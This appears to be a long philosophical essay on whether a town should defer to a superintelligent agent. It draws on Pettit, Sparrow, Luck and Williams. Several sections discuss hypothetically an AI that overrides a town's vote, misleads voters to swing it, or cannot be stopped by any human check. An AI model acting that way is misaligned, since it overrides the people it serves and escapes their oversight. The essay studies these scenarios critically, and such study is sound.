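This is a reason to want more than testimony, but perhaps not a reason to ignore it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives us knowledge at best and that understanding has a value of its own, but denies that ignoring a reliable source would improve our understanding. Eleanor would be no closer to understanding the ethics of eating meat if she ignored what she was told, and she would probably go on eating it.

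Sliwa goes further and argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. In one of her everyday examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and ask a friend whose judgement they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to contribute more than Sara's. They already know that Tom's parents would happily pay, so their question is only about fairness. Sliwa thinks they have two good reasons to ask. They may be biased, since they will have to find the money themselves if Tom's parents don't pay, and people who know they are biased often can't tell how much to correct for it. The friend may also be better at noticing unfairness, much as a radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays notices what a beginner misses.

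Both reasons apply to the agent. The 620 objectors may be biased in favor of a valley they walk in every Sunday, and the agent may have studied far more reservoirs than they have. If Sliwa is right, Eleanor's case bothers us because of moral ignorance, controversy or ulterior motives, rather than the testimony itself. Sliwa also describes Sam, who phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child when it would ruin his new suit. It is disturbing that Sam has to ask, but he should certainly listen to the answer.

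These cases do not support full reliance on a superior, though. The reservoir is controversial much as eating meat is, so it belongs with the cases that Sliwa explains by something other than testimony. Tom and Sara also have other friends, and they ask about only one wedding. When their friend says it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, they are still free not to. Sliwa defends taking someone's word for a moral belief, which a voter could do without giving anyone the power to decide for her.

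The argument also bears on whether there are moral facts. If there are, trusting an expert about them should seem no stranger than trusting a geographer about rivers. Some philosophers think it does seem stranger, and count this against moral realism. Sliwa sees no general difference between the two kinds of trust, which would leave realists with no difference to explain.

An agent could also give its reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes cooperative testimony from testimony in which the listener mainly defers, and argues that the cooperative kind can produce moral understanding. If the agent explained its reasoning about the graveyard to the town and answered questions until people could handle the next case themselves, Hills's complaint would be much weaker, though this works only for reasoning that people can follow.

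### Promising to obey

So far the town has considered the agent's directives subject by subject. It might instead promise to do whatever the agent says from now on. In "God and Human Attitudes" (1971), the philosopher James Rachels argued that no moral agent could make such a promise, even to God. He held that worshipping God means recognising an unqualified claim on one's obedience. But a moral agent has to act on her own judgement of what is right, and she can't do that while granting anyone such a claim. Rachels concluded that no being could be worthy of worship, and therefore that there could be no God.

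Believers may say that the promise is harmless because God is perfectly good and would never command anything wrong. Rachels answered that we could recognise a being as God only by first judging that it was good, which would include judging whether its commands were right. Recognising God therefore depends on our own moral judgement, so we can't give that judgement up.

Philip Quinn, in "Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy" (1975), replied that a believer can accept that she must obey every command of God and still use her judgement about which commands are God's. If a voice tells her to do something she is convinced is wrong, she can conclude that the voice isn't God's, so she never has to choose between obedience and conscience.

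Quinn's solution works less well for an artificial superior. A perfectly good God can't issue a wicked command, so if a command is wicked, that is evidence it came from somewhere else. The town, however, knows where its agent's messages come from. If the agent ordered it to open the sluices while families were still in their houses, the town could conclude that someone had tampered with the agent, or that it had never been as good as people thought. Either way, the residents would be checking its orders against their own consciences. They would be promising to obey unless an order seemed clearly wrong, which is a sensible but conditional promise, like one made to a harbour pilot.

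Rachels's argument doesn't rule out more limited commitments. Suppose someone gives his car keys to a friend before a party and tells her not to return them whatever he says. He has used his judgement to bind himself, but only for one evening and to a friend he chose.

### Judgement that nobody uses

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman give a different reason for keeping decisions, which would apply even if the agent never made a mistake. In "AI and Phronesis", they start from Aristotle's idea of phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to judge particular situations well and give each consideration its proper weight. Aristotle thought that people flourish by exercising such capacities and acquire them through practice. A judge who leaves more of her sentencing to guidelines exercises less judgment, as does a personnel manager who lets an algorithm sift the applicants. Eisikovits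 and Feldman worry that as AI takes over such decisions, people will lose some of this ability, including in areas where they still decide for themselves.

They also acknowledge that if an algorithm would treat defendants more fairly, it seems wrong to keep a worse judge on the bench for the sake of her moral development, when a man could serve two extra years as a result. They reply that people value being able to judge as well as getting good outcomes, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth the loss. This falls well short of showing that the judge should keep her job. The argument is more persuasive about the reservoir, because the people who would get practice at judging are largely the people who would suffer from a bad decision, although the families in the valley might object to others practising on a decision that affects their homes.

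The argument depends on a general claim about how practical wisdom develops, and how quickly that wisdom would fade is an empirical question. Most people in a large democracy already decide very little about reservoirs. But a town that hadn't made a difficult decision in thirty years would struggle to notice if its agent started to go wrong, even if the town still had the legal power to overrule it.

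The principle of epistemic heed is a compromise. It holds that people should exercise their own reason as much as possible, and should also heed a superintelligence's opinion whenever possible. To heed an opinion is to pay careful attention to it without simply adopting it. A voter would first form her own view of the reservoir, then find out what the agent thinks, how it reached that conclusion and what data it used. Where the two views differ, she would seriously consider that she might be mistaken, and would tend to follow the agent when its superiority is evident. Reasoning for herself can be good for her even if the agent was going to be right anyway, just as walking is good for people who could drive.

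### When you have listened and still disagree

The difficult case is a voter who has done all of this and still thinks the reservoir is wrong. If heeding the agent means that she must now give way, she is still deferring to it, just with more work beforehand. If she may vote as she would have anyway, it is hard to see what the agent's superior judgement has contributed.

Over the same 2,000 questions, the town and the agent would disagree 760 times, and the town would be right in only 130 of those disagreements, or about 17%. A town that always deferred to the agent would get 1,800 answers right. A town that kept its own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, would get about 1,675 right. Keeping its own answer would improve the town's results only if it were right more than half the time when it did so.

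A voter who wants to hold out therefore needs some sign that this is one of the agent's mistakes, and the strength of her feeling isn't a good one. Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. The total of a long column of figures may be out by thousands without anyone noticing. But if all the figures are whole numbers and the total contains a fraction, anyone can see that it is wrong, however small the error. An agent's plan may be clearly mistaken in this way if, say, it gives the same orchard two different owners. The voter might also know something that the agent never considered, in which case she should tell it and see whether its recommendation changes. If it has already considered the orchard and still recommends the reservoir, she can't go on treating the orchard as evidence that only she has.

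Other disagreements are about values. She may accept every forecast and still care more about the valley, and less about cheap water, than the agent assumed in its plan. The 17% is little evidence about who is right in this kind of disagreement unless there is a correct way to weigh the two and the agent has shown that it can find it. Heeding the agent would then mean that she makes sure she knows what she and other people would lose under her preference, and then votes according to it.

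A voter might also be unable to follow the agent's reasoning at all, so she couldn't weigh it against her own. She would have to judge by its record and by how bad each mistake would be. She could still ask it for the best plan that leaves the valley dry for another five years.

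## The case for refusing: freedom under a benevolent superior

A voter who takes the agent's advice but makes the decision herself assumes that the decision is hers to make. But an agent that could overturn any vote might let the town's votes stand for a hundred years simply because it was kind. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think the townspeople would be unfree throughout.

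### What it means to have a master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the republican idea of freedom to the Roman contrast between slaves and free people. A free person could make the ordinary choices of life whatever anyone else wanted, while a slave remained subject to his master's will however much latitude he was given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, he is becoming freer, but republicans think he is only getting better at coping with slavery.

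Pettit's name for this sort of power is domination. On his best-known definition, from 1997, someone dominates you to the extent that they have

1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in certain choices that you are in a position to make.

An agent interferes with a choice when it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. Because misrepresentation counts, an agent that only gives advice may still be able to interfere. If it could mislead the 121 extra voters the reservoir needs, it could decide the vote without giving anyone an order.

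"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, so an arbitrary power need not be random or unjust. Pettit gives an example of a power that is checked. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob may refuse her the keys tonight, but he does so on her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her.

The choices that matter most are those Pettit calls basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, communicating with other people and moving house. If your employer could fire you for your political opinions, he dominates you in one of these choices even if he never fires anyone, because you can speak your mind only as long as he lets you.

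### Why a kind master is still a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to a superintelligence that wishes us well. He begins with a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about AI try to work out how to give it good intentions, but Sparrow thinks this misses what is wrong with being a pet. A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner allows it, and our freedom would depend on the superintelligence in the same way.

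Sparrow argues that a friendly agent that interfered only when it was good for us would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. Pettit likewise counts benevolent paternalism as domination, because a paternalist replaces your interpretation of your interests with his own.

The agent might also build the reservoir and deny that it was being paternalistic, telling the 300 objectors that it was only doing what they would want on reflection. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought coercing a man for his own good might sometimes benefit him. But he objected to telling the man that his true self had agreed and so nobody was coercing him. The agent's forecast might be a reason to think the 300 will be glad of the reservoir one day, but it doesn't turn their votes against it into consent.

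A more modest agent might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like an executive serving a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. On his reading of Pettit, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, a town that remained unconvinced couldn't stop the agent, even after a year of hearings in which the agent answered every question about the valley. Republicans usually respond to unchecked power by reforming institutions, but Rost argues that there is nothing for them to reform when the power comes from the gap in ability itself.

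Sparrow takes the assumption about power from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and his argument depends on it. If an agent could only forecast river levels, and the town could check those forecasts against the river, the agent might be far more intelligent than anyone in the town without being the town's master.

### Building the friendliness in

Engineers might be able to guarantee that the agent would never turn on us. Sparrow distinguishes an agent that never wants to harm us from one that can't. The first could still harm us if it wanted to, and that power makes us unfree. For us to be free, the agent would have to be unable to act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to.

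Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also wonders whether a machine incapable of certain desires would be a genuine agent. This second doubt seems weak, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. His more serious worry is that engineers who fixed the agent's motives would also fix its idea of what is good for us, which might come to differ from ours.

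Pettit also thinks that internal limits reduce domination only if they disable someone in the way a deep-seated neurosis does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Good character therefore isn't enough, but a built-in incapacity might be, depending on what it prevents. An agent that can't act against the town's interests can still flood the valley after the town votes no, if it thinks a reservoir is in the town's interests. It would be more like Bob with Andrea's keys if it couldn't act against the town's vote or mislead the voters. Built-in obedience would therefore answer the republican complaint better than built-in friendliness, although the town might then have to worry about the engineers.

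### Looking the powerful in the eye

In a republic, rich and poor citizens can look each other in the eye, because neither has to fear the other's whims. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. Sparrow argues that we would fail it with a superintelligence, because we would have a strong incentive to please it, as cats and dogs please us to get fed. We would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react.

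Sparrow treats the test mainly as a question about how people feel, assuming that people who feel dominated are usually right. In Pettit's recent version, the question is whether the other party's power to interfere gives you good reason for fear or deference. How you feel doesn't settle that, because a free person may be timid without good reason and a slave may be brave.

The reason someone defers therefore matters. A voter passes the test if she accepts the agent's rainfall forecast because its forecasts are usually right, but she fails if she votes for the reservoir because she fears what the agent might do to a town that ignored its advice. So people can defer to a superior's beliefs without losing any republican freedom, as long as they could safely stop.

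### Should we want God to exist?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow by setting out his argument in steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want to live without domination.
3. If we should want to live without domination, we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.

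Premise 3 relies on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

Luck uses an analogy to explain why Sparrow's argument would matter so much if it worked. Most people are willing to board a plane despite the risk of a fatal crash, because the best outcome is a safe arrival and the odds are good. If the best outcome were a traumatic hijacking that everyone survived, nobody would need to know the odds to refuse. Sparrow's argument suggests that superintelligence is like the second flight, because even its best outcome would be bad.

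Luck then puts God in place of the superintelligence. His minimal definition of God, based on the philosopher Richard Swinburne's, is an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Sparrow's reasons for premise 3 all seem to apply. God's goodness gives us no control over what God does. God might consult us, but we couldn't overthrow God if we disliked the result. A perfectly good being can't want to do wrong, yet people don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, we should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. Rachels's argument against worship concerned obedience to God, but Luck's parallel depends only on God's power, so it also applies to a God who has never given an order.

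A republican could accept this conclusion, since someone might well prefer not to have a master in heaven. The philosopher Guy Kahane takes seriously a similar preference, a person's wish that no being knew her completely. But Luck is writing for "pro-theists", who want God to exist whether or not they believe that God does. They have to reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests premise 1.

Luck compares two futures. In both, humanity has a friendly superintelligence, sinks into decadence, and decides to attack any alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. In the first, the superintelligence can't act against our interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops us. The second future is clearly better, even though the superintelligence dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, which means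 as free as possible while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing parents' unchecked power altogether would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

Neither example gives much support to benevolent paternalism. The superintelligence in the second future protects other beings from us. Even Mill defined freedom as pursuing our own good in our own way only so long as we don't try to deprive others of theirs. This principle would allow an agent to stop the town from flooding its neighbours, but not to build the town a reservoir for the town's own good. As for parents, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Legal rights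 for children reduced their parents' arbitrary power, and this was an improvement. Luck himself says that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

The two futures show that freedom isn't the only thing worth wanting. Sparrow should therefore give up premise 2, at least if it means that people who want freedom must reject every possible dominator, all things considered. He can still say that domination is always bad in one respect. This is a small concession, since he already allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. The pro-theist should give up premise 1 if it means that we should want as much freedom as possible, but can still regard God's power over us as a real drawback. The two concessions are nearly the same. Once both sides have made them, people deciding whether to build a superintelligence again have to ask how likely it is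 to go well and what they would gain if it did.

God is good by definition in this discussion, but somebody would have to make a superintelligence good, so its goodness is also less certain. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

### Possible interference and probable interference

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that republicans needed a new definition of freedom. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that your freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with you later. On this view, slaves are unfree because their masters are likely to interfere. Defenders of the view also count the combinations of actions open to a person, as well as the actions he chooses. They can therefore explain why a slave who keeps out of trouble by reading his master's moods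 is still unfree, since he can't both insult his master and stay safe.

Carter, in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), concludes that people who define freedom in terms of domination and people who define it in terms of probable interference will give very similar answers about who is freer than whom. He calls this the equivalent-judgements thesis. It might hold because the two are ultimately the same thing, or because they are distinct but usually occur together.

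The builders of a friendly superintelligence would be trying to combine enormous power to interfere with almost no chance of unwelcome interference. If they succeeded, the town would lose hardly any freedom on Carter and Kramer's view but a great deal on Pettit's.

Republicans reply that it matters how interference becomes improbable. You can make a master into a better person, or you can make him less of a master. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want protections that make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario where someone has the power to interfere. This includes scenarios in which that person would like to use it. Here are two invented cases:

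| Who might overrule the town's vote | Chance of wanting to | Chance of succeeding if it wants to | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly agent that nobody can stop | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| A county council that the courts can stop | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The overall chance of interference is the same in both cases, so on the probability view these figures give no reason to call the town freer in either. A republican would say the town is much freer under the council, because the courts would stop the council 19 times out of 20 if it wanted to overrule a vote, while nothing would stop the agent. Goldwater adds that Pettit regards the link between slavery and unfreedom as conceptual, so on Pettit's view a slave would be unfree even if the chance of interference were zero.

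This commits republicans to saying that people are unfree in some surprising cases. A gentle giant could overpower anyone in his village, and a class of students could chase their professor off campus if they acted together. The law can restrain the giant. Republicans say that the students don't dominate the professor unless they are organised, or nearly organised, to act together.

These answers don't help with a being that nobody can restrain. If the cosmic host Bostrom describes exists, knows about us and could interfere here whenever it liked, it would seem to dominate us already. Pettit holds that people can be unfree without knowing it, so we may have been unfree throughout history. That may be true, but this kind of unfreedom has never made a difference to anyone's life, and it is hard to believe that it is the main thing wrong with slavery.

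The disagreement may matter less to the town in practice than it seems to. The 1% in the table is made up, and the town has no obvious way to estimate the real figure for a mind whose reasoning it can't follow. If the real figure might be 20%, someone who cares only about the probability of interference also has good reason to want an agent that courts or voters could stop.

### Why it matters who decides

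People value running their own lives partly because they are good at it. You usually know better than a stranger what you enjoy and can put up with. If a superior agent chooses better than you do, this reason largely disappears. On the earlier figures, the agent is right much more often than the town, so the town can't justify deciding for itself by pointing to its results.

Mill gave a different reason in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill accepted that others might guide such a person safely along a good path, but asked what he would then be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace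 the men and women of his day with them.

This reason still holds when a superior agent would choose better than the townspeople, but the agent could act on it too. It might leave many decisions to the town, including some it expected the town to get wrong, as a swimming teacher lets go of a child in the shallow end. The townspeople could then develop as much as Mill would wish while the agent kept the power to step in. So his argument gives a benevolent superior a reason to leave people plenty of choices, but it doesn't show that it must give up its power over them.

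A third reason is that people owe self-determination to one another as equals. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, holds that every person has a claim against standing in a relation of inferiority to another person. This claim doesn't depend on how well either of them chooses. Even if you would manage your neighbour's money better than he does, he can object if you take over his bank account.

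This reason still holds in full, but it may not apply to an artificial agent. Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can stand in the relation he objects to, and that ranking an individual below a collective body would be a category mistake. On that view, the town couldn't be inferior to the agent in the relevant sense, but it could be inferior to the agent's owners. If the directors of a company could tell the agent what to recommend, the townspeople would have a complaint against the directors.

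Pettit's complaint applies more widely than Kolodny's, because he allows any agent, including a collective one, to be the dominating party. It is also harder to satisfy. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a powerful person can stop subordinating others by refusing to use or endorse his power. On Pettit's own view, domination lasts as long as the power does, so an agent that was modest about its position would still dominate the town.

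### The town's freedom and the valley's

If the agent overruled the vote of 620 to 380, the town would lose control of what happens to the valley, though no single voter ever had that control. In a town of 1,000 voters, one person's yes vote decides the matter only if the other 999 split 500 to 499. The 380 on the losing side would even get the reservoir they wanted.

Republicans would say that the 380 had lost something as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a colony that an empire governs lightly with the same colony after it wins independence and elects a more active government. A colonist who votes against the new government's taxes and loses may face more interference than before. Republicans still think the colony has become freer, because the empire could have done whatever it liked. Joseph Priestley wrote of the American colonies that a power that could make them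 pay one penny could make them pay their last. The outvoted colonist now shares control of her government, as the 380 had shared control of the town's decision.

A share of control is less comforting to people who stand to lose their homes. If the town held another vote after a month of discussion and approved the reservoir by 680 to 320, with the valley's families in the minority, it would be governing itself while preparing to flood their houses. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that republican freedom defeats itself in this way. As Lovett and Pettit summarise his argument, the state will dominate the people unless they can control it, but if they can, they have dominating control over every individual.

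Republicans usually answer that citizens must have an effective way to contest what the government does. The town would have to give the families its reasons, hear their objections on the same terms as anyone else's, and let them appeal to an impartial body. The 680 would also have less power over the valley if they united only over the reservoir than if they were always ready to vote against it.

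If the 680 were a lasting majority, the families might welcome an agent that could veto the flooding. It would protect their choice of where to live by taking the decision away from the town. They would keep their houses, although on Pettit's theory they would have exchanged one master for another unless they had some control over the agent.

The reasons for valuing self-determination are also stronger for the families than for the town. People know more about their own lives than about the region's water supply, and they develop more by running a household than by casting one vote in 1,000. The town's appeal to equality is weaker than it may seem, because the voters would still be equal to one another if an agent decided everything and none of them had a say. Each voter's loss would be real but small, a thousandth of the control over the town's water, while a family that the agent moved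 out of the valley against its will would lose control of where it lives.

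## The case for refusing: loyalty to humanity

Republicans would object to an unchecked human master as much as to a superior intelligence. A townsperson might object to the agent simply because it isn't one of us. She could admit that it is wise and kind, and even that the town could vote it out, and still think that humans should side with one another when an outsider judges them.

Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, gives the most influential defence of loyalty to humanity. He starts by discussing the old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the universe. Renaissance writers who celebrated human dignity held this belief, as did Luther, who thought that humans were wretchedly fallen but that their fall mattered enormously to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell held it too when he dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are. Williams argues that there is no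 test of cosmic importance, though someone who feels crushed by the size of the universe seems to think that we have taken one and got a very low mark.

If there is no cosmic point of view, human beings can't matter or fail to matter from it, but they can still matter to one another. When firefighters hear that people are in a burning building, they do everything they can to get them out, without first asking how intelligent they are. Williams thinks that "it's a human being" is a reason to save someone, and that it implies only that human beings matter more to us.

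The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that critics of this attitude don't need a cosmic point of view either. A vegetarian who thinks that a pig's pain is as bad as her own is making a human judgement, just as Williams is. So his first step shows that neither of them can appeal to a cosmic point of view, but not which of them is right.

He also allows that we might one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. The cosmic host, whose norms Bostrom thinks we have reason to follow, might qualify if we ever made contact with it.

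### The managerial aliens

Williams imagines several kinds of alien visitor. If they wanted to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that against a tiger he defended "not my right, but myself". It would be harder to know what to do about kindly aliens who only wanted to live rather closely with us, but whose faces seemed to seethe with worms.

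In the main case, the aliens are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable, and they have been much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies become unstable if a species asserts itself too much or keeps too much cultural independence. They will therefore painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" isn't one, and loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept too. He thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration because she is human. We seldom have to appeal to it openly, because no other creature on Earth can reply by appealing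 to its own species.

The collaborators have to persuade other humans, but they can use arguments that the aliens would also accept. Such arguments might not favour collaboration. Two very different species might agree on every universal principle and conclude that they should sign a non-aggression pact and live apart, each keeping its peculiarities. But if the two are going to live together, and the aliens know from long experience that tolerating our prejudices leads to instability and injustice, then Williams says the collaborators must be right.

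Williams then supposes that the aliens, still benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted, might conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never be better until we are gone. He doesn't claim that such aliens would necessarily think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he doesn't see how a collaborator who objected could be sure that his objection wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

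### From reform to removal

A collaborator who accepts the reform doesn't have to accept the removal. Suppose he gives up his contempt for foreigners because the aliens have shown him that it causes wars. His principle may be that nobody should keep a harmful prejudice merely because it is his own, which implies nothing about killing people who have prejudices. He may also believe that it is wrong to kill innocent people to make a better world. That principle would protect the aliens as much as us, so he can defend it to them without mentioning the human species.

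Someone who thinks that only the total amount of good matters can't reply in this way, and Williams expects utilitarians to collaborate with the aliens. But even a utilitarian could notice that the aliens can remove our prejudices painlessly in the first part of the story, while nobody can reform them in the second. A collaborator who agreed to the treatment because it would work should ask what went wrong with it before agreeing to anything else.

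Williams still has a point about confidence. If the collaborator has accepted that the aliens recognise his prejudices better than he does, they can tell him that his principle against killing the innocent is another prejudice. Once he lets them decide which of his convictions are prejudices, he has no grounds left to object. It would be safer to accept their corrections one at a time, on evidence he can assess. He could also refuse removal without being sure he was unbiased, since nobody could undo it if the aliens were wrong.

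The same goes for the agent in the town. A voter might agree that 300 objections to the reservoir come from attachment to the status quo, because the agent has a good explanation of how it knows. That doesn't commit her to accepting whatever it calls a bias next year.

### What loyalty can refuse

If the police tell a mother that her son has committed a burglary, loyalty gives her a reason to find him a lawyer and visit him in prison, but no evidence that he is innocent. If the aliens predicted that humans would start forty more wars this century, our loyalty to one another wouldn't make the prediction less likely to be true.

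Williams holds that things can be better only from some point of view, so he wouldn't say that "This part of the universe would be better without humans" is a truth that loyalty lets us ignore. The aliens' values might favour removing us while ours opposed it, and we would have no neutral standard for calling their verdict the true one.

Moral realists can't so easily reject the claim that the world would be better without us, because if it were true, they would have to believe it. Loyalty could then justify resistance only if people may sometimes protect their own even when that isn't best overall. Many people think a mother may refuse to help convict her son of burglary, but few think she may help him commit another. So loyalty would justify humans in defending themselves much more readily than in attacking their neighbours.

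Williams's own theory of reasons supports the resisters less than one might expect. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes his view that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. These include her desires, loyalties and emotional habits. If the agent is right that the 300 would come to support the reservoir by deliberating soundly from what they already care about, on this theory they may already have a reason to vote for it, even if they don't know it.

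But the theory also distinguishes between persuading the 300 and altering them. If the agent painlessly deleted their attachment to the valley, it would get the same 680 votes without showing that any of the voters had a reason to change. The managerial aliens' offer is closer to deletion than to persuasion. Grau complains that the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's main critics, seems to find nothing wrong with such brainwashing.

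Loyalty to humanity is also a poor guide to whether the town should build the reservoir, though it might be a reason not to let the agent decide. There are people on both sides of the vote, so the 380 could use the slogan "Defend humanity" as easily as the 620, and the agent wants to build the reservoir so that people will have water.

### The comparison with racism

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism", which, according to *Science and Speciesism*, he defined as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. In *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), he replied to Williams that it is far-fetched to think a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever find that only removing us would prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that were so, Singer thinks we should reject the instinct to back our tribe, race or species right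 or wrong, and should answer Williams, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

Suppose Williams's visitors arrive in a slaveholding town in 1850. They have long experience of just societies, and they propose to abolish slavery and a good deal of the local culture with it. When a townsman wavers, a slaveholder asks him which side he is on. The townsman should join the visitors. He needs to know who is right, and the slaveholder has only reminded him who his neighbours are. Loyalty alone can't distinguish the slaveholder's case from the resisters', since he is loyal too.

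Williams knew that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence. But he thought loyalty to humanity has a different structure from racism. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom said only "he's black". They made false claims about intelligence or character, which served to keep the racist system going. People who say "it's a human being" don't usually back it up with further reasons.

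Savulescu replied in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009) that this difference is accidental. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation, while a defender of humanity could offer a bad one, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and never claimed that the difference proved humanity's innocence. Grau's reply is fair to Williams, but it does not answer the objection, because a racist who gave no reasons would be no better than one who gave bad ones.

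Williams has a better reply to the comparison with racism in the case of animals. Women and black people could speak for themselves and demand a justification from those who excluded them, whereas animals will never be able to, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. He thinks a white man who sees his relations with other human beings that way is already prejudiced. But Williams recognises that intelligent aliens could answer back, so this difference between loyalty to humanity and racism disappears when humans face a superior intelligence.

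### What it is to be human

Savulescu also argues that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He thinks we instead value the capacities that make someone a person, such as rationality and self-awareness. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us.

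Grau, following the philosopher Cora Diamond and others, replies that the biologist's concept is the wrong one. People had an idea of "human being" long before they knew about chromosomes, and the silicon neighbours would fall under it because they have lived among us as human beings. Diamond has also defended Williams against critics, including Singer and Jeff McMahan, who she thinks misunderstood him. Grau borrows her example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or self-awareness, so if those were all we valued, our horror at the idea would be hard to explain. McMahan bluntly asks of such examples whether the practice refutes the theory or the reverse.

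If the ordinary idea of a human being can include people made of silicon, though, it might stretch further. Some people might see an artificial agent as one of us if it had lived in the town for a century and taught most of the children there to read. The resisters would then have to explain why it was still an outsider.

*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) defends Williams against Savulescu and concludes that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist. According to Grau, Patrone defends Williams's theory of reasons in more detail than he does. Savulescu had objected that on this theory, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. But Williams can say that such a parent already has a reason if he could come to care by thinking soundly about other things that matter to him. Grau adds that if there are reasons that don't depend on anyone's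 motivation, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. These replies make it respectable to care about people because they are human, but they don't show that the resisters are right, and Patrone doesn't discuss the aliens.

Savulescu reaches some uncomfortable conclusions. He thinks moral status comes in degrees, so he accepts that more intelligent people have more of a right to live. He also suggests that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". He would let us resist someone who tried to kill us for the sake of a better world, partly because he thinks self-interest can give us reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a universal morality could itself justify resistance.

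### An observer who takes on all suffering

Critics of speciesism often correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and cares about everyone's suffering equally. This observer is a kind of superior judge, and Williams asks what it would be like to be one. He thinks that if every creature's pain were as vivid to us as our own, even for a few seconds, it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that experience would annihilate the planet.

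Singer and Savulescu reply that Williams has described an observer who cares only about suffering. One who also counted happiness would want to destroy the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness, and Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect that. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much comfort. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death.

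This argument works only if the observer feels suffering as we do. A surgeon can know how bad a patient's pain is without feeling it, and she operates better for that. A superior intelligence might likewise weigh all the suffering in the world calmly. Its calm might make it a better judge of how much suffering there is, but Williams would deny that this gave it a standard outside human life for correcting ours. He thinks that we should extend our sympathies to animals, and that when we do, we act on a human disposition, the one we call "humane".

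### Loyalty as a kind of partiality

Most people think it permissible to favour their families, and loyalty to humanity might be a wider form of that loyalty. McMahan rejects the comparison. In *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan, 2005), written before Williams's essay came out, he distinguishes two sources of moral reasons. Someone's intrinsic properties, such as self-awareness, can give everyone a reason to treat her well. A special relation gives reasons only to the people in it, so a father has reasons to look after his child that strangers don't.

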